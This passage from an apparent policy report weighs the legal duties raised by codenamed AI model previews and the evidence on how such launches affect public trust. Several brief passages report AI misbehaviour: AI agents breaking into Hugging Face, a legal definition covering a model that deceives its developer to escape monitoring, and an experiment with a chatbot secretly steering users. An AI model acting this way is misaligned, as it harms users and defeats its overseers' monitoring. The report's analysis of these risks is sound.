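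The provider might also argue that the text isn't personal data once OpenRouter has replaced users' identities with scrambled identifiers. The Court of Justice partly supported this argument in September 2025, in a case between the EU's data protection supervisor and its bank resolution board. It held that such data might not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. But it also held that whoever collected the data must still tell people about the recipient, because that duty depends on what the collector knows. Any names in the text would still be personal data.

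Controllers must also tell people if they plan to send personal data outside the EU, and must protect the data when they do. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers to China, including about €45 million for failing to explain the transfers properly, in part because TikTok had not named China. A router that passes Europeans' prompts to an unnamed company with servers in an unnamed country could face the same complaint. No data protection authority has announced a decision about a hidden-name model, so nobody knows how strictly regulators would apply these rules to a free preview for programmers.

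### Two previews compared

The table applies these laws to two typical launches. In one, an American developer enters an unnamed variant on Arena. In the other, a foreign developer offers a free preview worldwide through a router.

| Law | Unnamed variant on Arena, US developer | Free worldwide preview on a router, foreign developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Probably not deployment, because visitors compare answers and vote | Unsettled for a model above 10²⁶ calculations; smaller models are outside the law |
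| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Probably not deployment, but a large developer must register | Unsettled in the same way; a large developer must register if the model operates in New York |
| EU AI Act | Unsettled, because people use the model freely but the purpose is testing | Probably on the market, which means documentation, a public training summary and usually an EU representative |
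| GDPR | Arena must disclose that developers receive conversations; a user can ask which ones | Hard to reconcile with an unnamed provider that keeps prompts for its own purposes |
| China's generative AI measures | Don't apply unless the public in mainland China is the audience | Probably don't apply, for the same reason |
| US federal law | No compulsory review | No compulsory review, though export rules may restrict what Americans send to some foreign companies |

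The Arena case is easier because the site uses unreleased models only for evaluation. There is also a practical reason not to count every private test as a deployment. A developer that tried 27 variants, as Meta apparently did before Llama 4, might then have to publish 27 transparency reports, most of them about models it would never release.

But Arena's visitors do get free answers, and some probably come for those and vote as an afterthought. The EU's definition has no equivalent of California's "primary purpose" test, so the same visit could count as an evaluation under California law and as a supply of the model under EU law.

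The router case depends more on facts that outsiders can't see. Ox Alpha's users could only estimate its size until Z.ai published the specifications. A foreign developer might also object that California can't regulate a company with no office there. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, but California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state, Cooley notes. A preview open to Californians gives the state a stronger claim than a model that nobody there can use.

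SB 53 and RAISE count affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million threshold for large developers. Xiaomi sells phones and cars worth many times that amount, so its AI team would count as a large developer if it trained a big enough model. An independent start-up with an equally powerful model might owe only the short report.

### Reporting dangerous abilities

A company can reveal a model's name without publishing a safety report, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. It launched the model on 14 April 2025, after the Quasar and Optimus trials, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so OpenAI would not publish a separate card for it. In May, OpenAI opened a web page with safety results for several of its models, including GPT-4.1. For about a month, developers were paying for the model without a safety report from OpenAI.

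OpenAI had a reasonable case, since it was ready to launch a more capable model, o3, the same week, and a weaker model is unlikely to add new dangers. But outsiders had to accept its judgment that GPT-4.1 was weaker in the ways that mattered. SB 53 wasn't yet law. If OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 today, the law would require the short report only if training had used more than 10²⁶ calculations, and OpenAI hasn't published how many it used.

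People who favour earlier reporting can point out that the danger begins with access, whether or not a launch has been announced. A model that could help someone break into a hospital's network could do so as Ox Alpha just as well as under the name GLM-5.3-Flash. An anonymous preview may even be riskier than a normal launch, because it is free, anyone can join, and independent experts don't know which earlier models to compare it with.

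Developers have several replies. A preview model runs on their own or their partners' machines, so they can switch it off, which they can't do after publishing the weights. Most previews log every prompt, which helps detect misuse. Many of the models are small and far less capable than the strongest ones. The preview also helps find problems, so a long report written beforehand would describe a model that might change within days, as Horizon Alpha did.

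These replies justify a shorter report for a preview, but not skipping the report. A developer that can't yet describe a model's dangerous abilities in a few lines hasn't tested for them, and is relying entirely on its logs and off switch for safety. The developer should run those tests before the public gets access. It would still need to let professional evaluators in earlier, under contract, because they often do the testing. California's exclusion treats these evaluators and thousands of anonymous programmers alike, provided that the main purpose is evaluation. Limiting the exclusion to people who have agreed to test the model under contract would fix most of the problem.

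Regulators could receive more detail than the public, because a full account of how a model helps with cyberattacks would also be useful to attackers. The EU and California already have confidential reporting channels, and SB 53 exempts risk reports on internal use from the state's public records law. Neither channel clearly covers the days before a public preview of a model too small to count as frontier or systemic-risk.

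Even requiring companies to report before outsiders first get access to a model would miss some harm. In July 2026, many AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reported that the breach had exposed a gap in the White House framework, which has no process for companies to publicly report incidents their models cause before release. State laws may not fill that gap. California's "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage). The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody and cost a few million dollars could fall outside this definition.

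The public might not learn much from incident reports, because California will publish only anonymized, combined information about them from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028.

### Keeping the name secret and disclosing the rest

Users could get most of what they need without learning a model's name, for example if someone accountable held the developer's identity. OpenRouter already knows who its stealth providers are, but the AI laws discussed here don't require a router to verify that information or keep it for a regulator. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, without their contact details, and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The state could extend this register with a confidential entry for each codename, which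 would let officials trace a model after an accident.

As written, the register would not cover many hidden-name launches, because it applies only to large companies with frontier models. A rule for platforms would cover more of them, since a few sites host nearly all the well-known previews. China's labelling rules for AI-generated content are a small precedent. They require hidden data in each generated file to include the provider's name "or code", so the authorities can trace a file even when an ordinary reader can't see who made it.

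Developers may worry that a regulator would leak the secret. That could happen, though Anthropic's Mythos became public through Anthropic's own error. The secret usually matters for only about two weeks.

Another remedy is to disclose the country where the provider is based and the country where its machines process the text. This would help European users with data transfers and let American companies know when to check the Entity List. Z.ai would have a strong objection, because a "China" label would bring back the prejudice it had tried to escape and narrow the possible providers to a handful of companies.

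OpenRouter could meet part of this objection by letting users block models from particular countries in their settings, without labelling the models. But anyone could then find a model's country by switching the setting on and off and watching whether the model disappeared, so users and developers would still be in conflict. Users seem to have the stronger claim when they send personal data or confidential code, because sending it abroad may be illegal, while a developer that loses a fair trial of its model loses only some goodwill. The developer has the better claim when a test is limited to public or invented material, and the platform could leave the label off if it enforced that limit.

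A developer would give up less by publishing a safety summary. The summary could state what the developer or an outside laboratory tested the model for, whether the model reached a level the developer considers dangerous, and which safeguards were on. Exact scores might help people identify the model, so the summary could give broad ranges instead. People might reasonably doubt a summary from a company they can't identify, so an outside evaluator could sign it under its own name. Otherwise, the developer could publish the same summary again when it reveals its identity, so that people would know whom to blame if the summary were false.

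The last remedy is a deadline for revealing who made the model. Arena already sets a similar two-week limit for developers who want an early public score. A 30-day limit on routers would have affected few of the known cases. It would have allowed Space Bunny Alpha's 26 days but not Owl Alpha's two months. It would mostly affect models whose makers never came forward.

Those makers would object most, because a deadline would force a company to put its name to a failure. Codenames would then offer much less protection, and companies might be less willing to test in public. They might instead show their models to a few chosen customers, who would know the developer and have a contract with it, but everyone else would lose a free early look.

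At the 30-day deadline, the developer could either reveal itself or delete the text it had collected and have the platform confirm the deletion to users. A company with a poor model could then stay anonymous by giving up the data. Users would still not know who had received their prompts, but they would know that the company no longer had them. The platform would have to check the deletion, which is difficult on someone else's machines, and deletion would not undo any training the provider had already done on the text. The option should therefore be open only to providers that promised from the start not to train on it.

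## Do hidden-name launches raise or lower public trust?

No published study appears to have measured how a hidden-name launch affects trust, so the evidence comes from real launches and from experiments on other kinds of disclosure. The closest work, Xi's study of 20 anonymous releases, tested whether outsiders could identify the models but not how users felt about them. A direct study would give the same model to three random groups. One would see its real name, one would see a codename and later learn the real name, and one would never learn who made it. Researchers would then ask all three what they thought of the model and its maker, and whether they would trust the maker's next product with private work.

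Trust in a model is also separate from trust in its company, its ranking, or its regulators. A programmer can trust a model to write good code without trusting the company that stores the prompts. Someone who trusts both may still doubt the ranking that praised the model, or doubt that any regulator has looked at it. One launch can raise one kind of trust and lower another. Arena's voters liked the Llama 4 model that Meta entered, but the discovery that nobody could download that version embarrassed both Meta and Arena.

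### Why heavy use is weak evidence of trust

People have used unnamed models heavily. Space Bunny Alpha alone handled more than 200 trillion tokens in 26 days. But it was free, and a programmer who gives it public code or a toy problem risks almost nothing. Use is better evidence of trust when people have something to lose, such as money or private files.

Surveys also find that many people use AI without trusting it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants. Only 35% to 37% of each major assistant's users expressed trust in AI in general. In a survey of 1,009 American adults by the privacy company Cloaked, 18% trusted AI companies to keep personal data secure, though most respondents still used AI services, according to ContentGrip's *Meta AI is the most trusted AI platform for personal data*.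 Cloaked profits from worries about privacy, so its figure deserves less weight than Zou's.

Ox Alpha's 343 million requests on OpenRouter may also have come from fairly few people. A coding agent can send hundreds of requests in a working day. If each user's agent sent 500 a day, about 100,000 people would reach that total in about a week.

*Is this Ox Alpha?*, a thread on the model's Hugging Face download page, shows how some users responded after the reveal. One thanked Z.ai for the weights. Another had used the model for "extensive coding tasks" and thought it was GLM 5.5. A third was going back to Kimi K3, a rival model. These users were interested in the model and the chips it ran on, and didn't seem to mind the secrecy. However, people who visit a model's download page are probably its keenest users, and anyone who felt deceived had little reason to go there.

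### Z.ai's share price

Z.ai trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so investors' reaction to the reveal is public. Its shares rose more than 12% after the announcement, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Zhipu AI shares jump*, a university's summary of a South China Morning Post report. The rise looks less impressive next to the company's gains on other good days.

| Trading day in 2026 | What had just happened | Z.ai's shares | For comparison |
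| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 February | Z.ai launched GLM-5, which it had tested as Pony Alpha | Up 29% | Up 42% at the day's peak |
| A Monday in June | Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, with no known codenamed trial | Up as much as 48% in the morning | No figure |
| 21 August | Ox Alpha had appeared the day before, with its maker unknown | Up 11.4% | MiniMax up 12.3% |
| 27 August | Z.ai had claimed Ox Alpha late the day before | Up more than 12% | Hang Seng Index down 0.3% |
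| 28 August | No further launch | Down more than 6% | MiniMax down more than 4% |

Chang's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* reports the largest jump, which followed a launch without a known codename. The February rise, reported in Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Pops After Chinese Startup Launches New Foundation Model*, did follow a hidden-name trial, but investors would have noticed GLM-5 anyway because it was a new flagship model.

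Z.ai's shares can also move by more than 10% for reasons unrelated to any reveal. On 21 August, when Z.ai had claimed nothing, shares of its rival MiniMax rose even more than Z.ai's (Leung, 2026, *HSI closes at 26,000 points on major tech gains*). Z.ai's shares then fell on 28 August (第一财经, 2026, *港股收盘丨恒生科技指数跌0.33% 智谱跌超6%*), leaving them only about 5% higher than before the reveal.

Z.ai also announced that the model had run on Chinese chips. Semiconductor shares led the Hong Kong market all that day, according to *港股收评* (2026), a closing report from the Chinese news service 中新经纬, so the chips may have affected Z.ai's share price more than the hidden name did. A share price also reflects expected profits, and a company can make money from customers who don't trust it.

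### What people wrote about the launches

Written reactions are a more direct measure of trust, although they come only from people who care enough to post. Willison found the secrecy around gpt2-chatbot amusing and annoying, and he published what seemed to be the model's standing instructions. They identified it as ChatGPT, but he warned that such instructions "aren't guaranteed to contain truthful information". Trying the model raised his opinion of it, but he still couldn't be sure who had made it.

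Opinions of Ox Alpha became more mixed after its real name was revealed. Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary mentions strong coding, but also occasional made-up answers and slow output. Either the praise during the free week was partly excitement, or people judged the model more strictly once they had to pay for it.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) is the largest study of reactions to AI releases. The researchers collected 668,063 posts made on 20 Reddit forums from October 2022 to December 2025. An AI classifier marked posts about a single model as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers compared the shares before and after each release. Four of the releases they discuss had codenamed trials first (GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 3), but they didn't study hidden names.

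GPT-5 met a backlash, even though visitors to Arena had already been voting on it under the name "summit". OpenAI could not have predicted this from the votes, because voters were comparing two answers, and people were angry that OpenAI had replaced a model they were used to. Opinion recovered around the time of GPT-5.1.

Grok 3's reception depended heavily on its maker and on politics. xAI had tested an early version as "chocolate", which hid the company from people voting on its answers, but the company's reputation influenced opinions of the model again once its name was revealed. This weakens the idea that a blind trial gives a model a reputation of its own, since people may judge the answers fairly during the trial and still judge the product by its owner afterwards.

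In the study, sentiment worsened most after the release of DeepSeek-R1, which its maker launched under its own name. The share of positive posts fell by 8.1 percentage points and the share of negative ones rose by 16.0. Users praised the engineering but complained about censorship, access and reliability. The censorship complaints fit Z.ai's belief that a Chinese model starts at a disadvantage. A codename wouldn't have prevented the complaints about access and reliability, since an overloaded service frustrates users whether or not they know who runs it.

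Comparing companies over time can also mislead. Over three years, negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27% to 46% of the total, while those about Anthropic fell from 49% to 27%. OpenAI often used codenames and Anthropic is not known to have launched a model under one, but this does not show that secrecy caused the difference. Posts about OpenAI grew steadily more negative in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and gpt2-chatbot appeared only near the end of that period. Negative posts about Google rose almost as fast, although it had only one famous codename. The researchers connect Anthropic's improvement to Claude Code, its programming tool.

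The backlash over Llama 4 in April 2025 damaged trust in a ranking more clearly than any hidden-name launch has. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that Meta's releases, on average, barely changed the mood on Reddit, but an average could hide a bad reaction to a single release.

People kept using Arena after the dispute. Seven months later, Rahimzadeh and colleagues themselves used its ranking to choose which companies to study. That shows they considered it a good list of important models, which takes less trust than believing that the third-placed model is better than the fourth.

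### Experiments on admitting to AI use

The best-known experiments on openness concern people who admit that they used AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on tasks ranging from analysis to art, with more than 5,000 participants according to the University of Arizona's account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed it fell by 20%. Gentler wording, such as adding that a person had checked the result, didn't remove the drop.

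The two researchers explain this through legitimacy, the sense that someone is following the rules of their role. They argue that breaking a rule reduces trust much more than following it builds trust, according to reading notes by Glessmer (2025), a university teacher. In one experiment, students trusted a teacher who admitted to grading with AI less than they trusted one who used a teaching assistant or one who gave no explanation.

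Trust fell most when somebody else revealed the AI use. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* describes a choice between a likely loss of trust for disclosing AI use and a larger loss for getting caught.

This result about exposure applies fairly well to hidden names. It suggests that a company will lose less trust if it reveals itself after a week than if an outsider exposes it, as happened to Cursor. It also gives a company a reason to announce itself once people have guessed correctly, as Z.ai did in both of its trials.

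The drops of 16% to 20% are a poor guide to hidden-name launches. They measure a penalty for using AI where people expected human work, and everyone who used Ox Alpha already knew it was AI. Its users later learned who had made it, which could raise or lower their opinion depending on the company. They could also tell that something was being withheld, because OpenRouter put the word "stealth" on its listing, whereas students whose teacher gave no explanation had no reason to think anything was missing.

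Other experiments found that disclosure can help. He, Huang and Meng, in *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads*, showed people advertisements written by humans, by ChatGPT and by both together, with and without naming the writer. In a field experiment on social media and in a survey, people responded better when they knew that ChatGPT was involved. One possible reason for the difference is that people don't expect an advertisement to be a personal effort, while students expect a teacher to read their work.

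*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some kinds of AI disclosure reduced trust in news articles, and described a trade-off between readers' wish for more transparency and their trust in the articles. Routers could face the same trade-off if they labelled models by country. Users might want the label and then use it to avoid models they would have liked. That would hurt Chinese developers, but it isn't a reason to think users are better off without the information.

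### Learning that something was hidden

In *Disclosing AI use can backfire*, the hidden fact was that a person had used a tool. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) studied a worse secret in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim. One group used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics and hidden motives during the conversation, and the other used an ordinary chat window. People who saw the warnings shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the chatbot's aim and rated the chatbot as less ethical, reliable and well intentioned.

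After the researchers explained the deception to everyone, trust in AI in general fell in both groups. This is the closest experimental evidence that learning about one secret can damage trust in unrelated products. It partly supports the worry that repeated secrecy makes people suspicious. But all the participants had talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the secret from that of the manipulation. Learning that a good free model came from a Chinese company, as Ox Alpha's users did, is also much milder than learning that a chatbot was working against you.

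In the researchers' pilot study of 12 people, participants noticed short tags placed directly under the chatbot's messages, but rarely used a detailed panel beside the conversation because it held too much information. If users of routers behave the same way, a few words next to a model's name will inform them better than a long licence agreement. OpenRouter's "stealth" label is therefore probably its most effective disclosure, and its general data terms are probably the least effective.

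Experiments on software updates suggest that people often don't notice a change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting an AI system after an update had made it worse, and another in which telling people that a model had changed helped repair their trust after a failure. These studies concern trust in a system's accuracy, and participants knew whose system it was. Still, they suggest that a one-line notice is worth publishing, for instance when a developer replaces the model behind a codename, as happened with Horizon Alpha.

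### When another model has answered

Undisclosed switching is worse in principle than a codename. A familiar name stays on the screen while a different model answers, so users falsely believe they are using the named model and have no reason to question it.

OpenAI sold access to a model called "chatgpt-4o-latest", which changed whenever the company updated ChatGPT. In March 2025, Willison (2025) complained that it was risky to build software on it because it tended to "change without warning". A program could behave differently from one day to the next. The word "latest" at least hinted at this, while Cursor's customers had no such hint about Kimi.

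The bigger dispute came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. Rahimzadeh and colleagues cite a study of about 1,500 posts from the "#Keep4o" campaign on X. Some posters depended on GPT-4o for their work, and others were attached to it and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had announced the change, so secrecy didn't cause the anger. But the campaign shows that many people care which model answers them, so a hidden switch would matter to them.

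Rahimzadeh and colleagues also paraphrase a complaint about GPT-5.1 from a user who said ChatGPT had ignored the model they had picked. This is closer to undisclosed switching, because the user believed the product had overridden their choice. One post can't show how often this happened or what ChatGPT did in that conversation, but it does show how quickly people can suspect a company of switching models when an answer disappoints them.

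Some sellers do appear to substitute other models. Xi cites an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to famous models, in which 45.83% of identity checks failed. Such checks make mistakes, but mistakes alone are hard to accept as the explanation for so high a failure rate. Customers often seem to have received a different model from the one advertised, which arguably left them worse off than Ox Alpha's users.

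Switching models in the middle of a conversation is harder to catch. A provider could save money by starting a conversation on an expensive model and continuing it on a cheaper one. The usual way to catch this is to train a classifier to recognize each model's writing. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that this fails because the second model picks up the first model's style, so the classifier attributes the new text to the first model. Retraining the classifier didn't solve the problem for substitutes it had never seen or those made by the same company.

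Customers therefore have to rely on what the company tells them about which model they are using, or on accidental disclosures like the label in Cursor's traffic. Companies that never switch models secretly can't easily prove it, so one company's hidden switch can also reduce trust in an honest competitor. A labelled codename is much less likely to do this.

### Trust in companies and governments

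Zou's survey offers the best support for letting people try a model before they judge its maker. She compared people who used an assistant with people who had only heard of it. Among people who had only heard of Claude, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the share was 54% among people who had only heard of it and 24 points higher among users. Well-known brands seem to get much of their trust from reputation, while lesser-known ones have to earn it through use.

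That should favour companies like Xiaomi and Meituan. Only 45% of the Americans in the survey knew of DeepSeek, the most famous Chinese developer, and 10% had used it in the past month. But people tend to choose assistants they already think well of, which must explain part of Claude's 35-point gap. Zou's survey can't show how much. Zou also works for a company, Profound, rather than a university.

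The same survey suggests why missing information about a provider matters. Nearly all respondents were concerned about privacy, but whether they acted on that concern depended on whether they knew their assistant's policy. When choosing between hypothetical subscriptions, they put the highest value on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations, at $11.20 a month. Ox Alpha users had two conflicting accounts of whether the provider kept their text, and could not look up the company's record.

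Companies with familiar names can be secretive too. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores leading developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The index doesn't measure public trust, so it can't show whether openness increases it. But codenames are only one form of secrecy, since a user who knows that a model comes from xAI may still know very little about how xAI made it.

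Before most of the 2026 launches, people trusted some governments more than others to regulate AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The low figure for China may help explain why Chinese developers want people to judge their models without knowing where they come from, although people can distrust a government and still like a company from that country.

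Hidden-name launches probably have little effect on trust in regulators, because regulators play no visible part in them. Someone who saw Ox Alpha on OpenRouter couldn't tell whether any official had tested it, but the same is true of most named models. The secrecy of the American testing framework is more likely to cause distrust. It dates from 2026, so Pew's survey can't show its effect.

### Earned trust or learned suspicion

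Supporters of hidden-name trials argue that users judge a codenamed model on merit and keep their opinion of it when they learn who made it. If this is right, lesser-known developers should gain more trust than famous ones, the gain should last until their next product, and they should need codenames less over time.

The first part of the argument is well supported. People do try unnamed models in large numbers, and Zou's figures suggest that trying a less familiar product improves opinions of it. There is much less evidence that the good opinion lasts once people know who made the model. Discussion of Grok 3 focused mainly on its owner even after a blind trial, and Z.ai's return to a codename for Ox Alpha may mean that Pony Alpha hadn't won the company a lasting reputation.

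Critics argue that repeated secrecy teaches people to doubt who is behind any tool. If they are right, users should become more cautious with each launch, and the doubt should spread to products with ordinary names. Usage so far suggests otherwise, since Space Bunny Alpha was used far more in autumn 2026 than Hunter Alpha had been in spring. But free access could keep use high while trust fell, and the token counts leave out cautious people and businesses that avoid anonymous models.

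Experts show signs of suspicion. Programmers compare token counts within hours of each new codename, and Cursor's secret came out because a customer didn't trust the product's name. These habits may be a reaction to years of secrecy, but they may also be simple curiosity, since Go players were already trying to identify Master in 2016, when hidden names were new.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about trust in different things. A trial can convince a hobbyist that a model is good and leave a company's lawyers more wary of routers. The argument that hidden-name launches earn trust is strongest when the listing is open about the secrecy and the developer comes forward within days. Suspicion is more reasonable when nobody ever claims the model, as with Cypher Alpha, or when a company secretly substitutes a different model under a familiar name.

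OpenRouter could settle part of the argument with records it probably already has. It could publish the share of Ox Alpha's users who went on to pay for GLM-5.3-Flash within a month, along with the same figure for free previews of named models. A higher share for Ox Alpha would be good evidence that a codename builds trust. This would also be the first data to distinguish users who trusted the model from those who liked the price.
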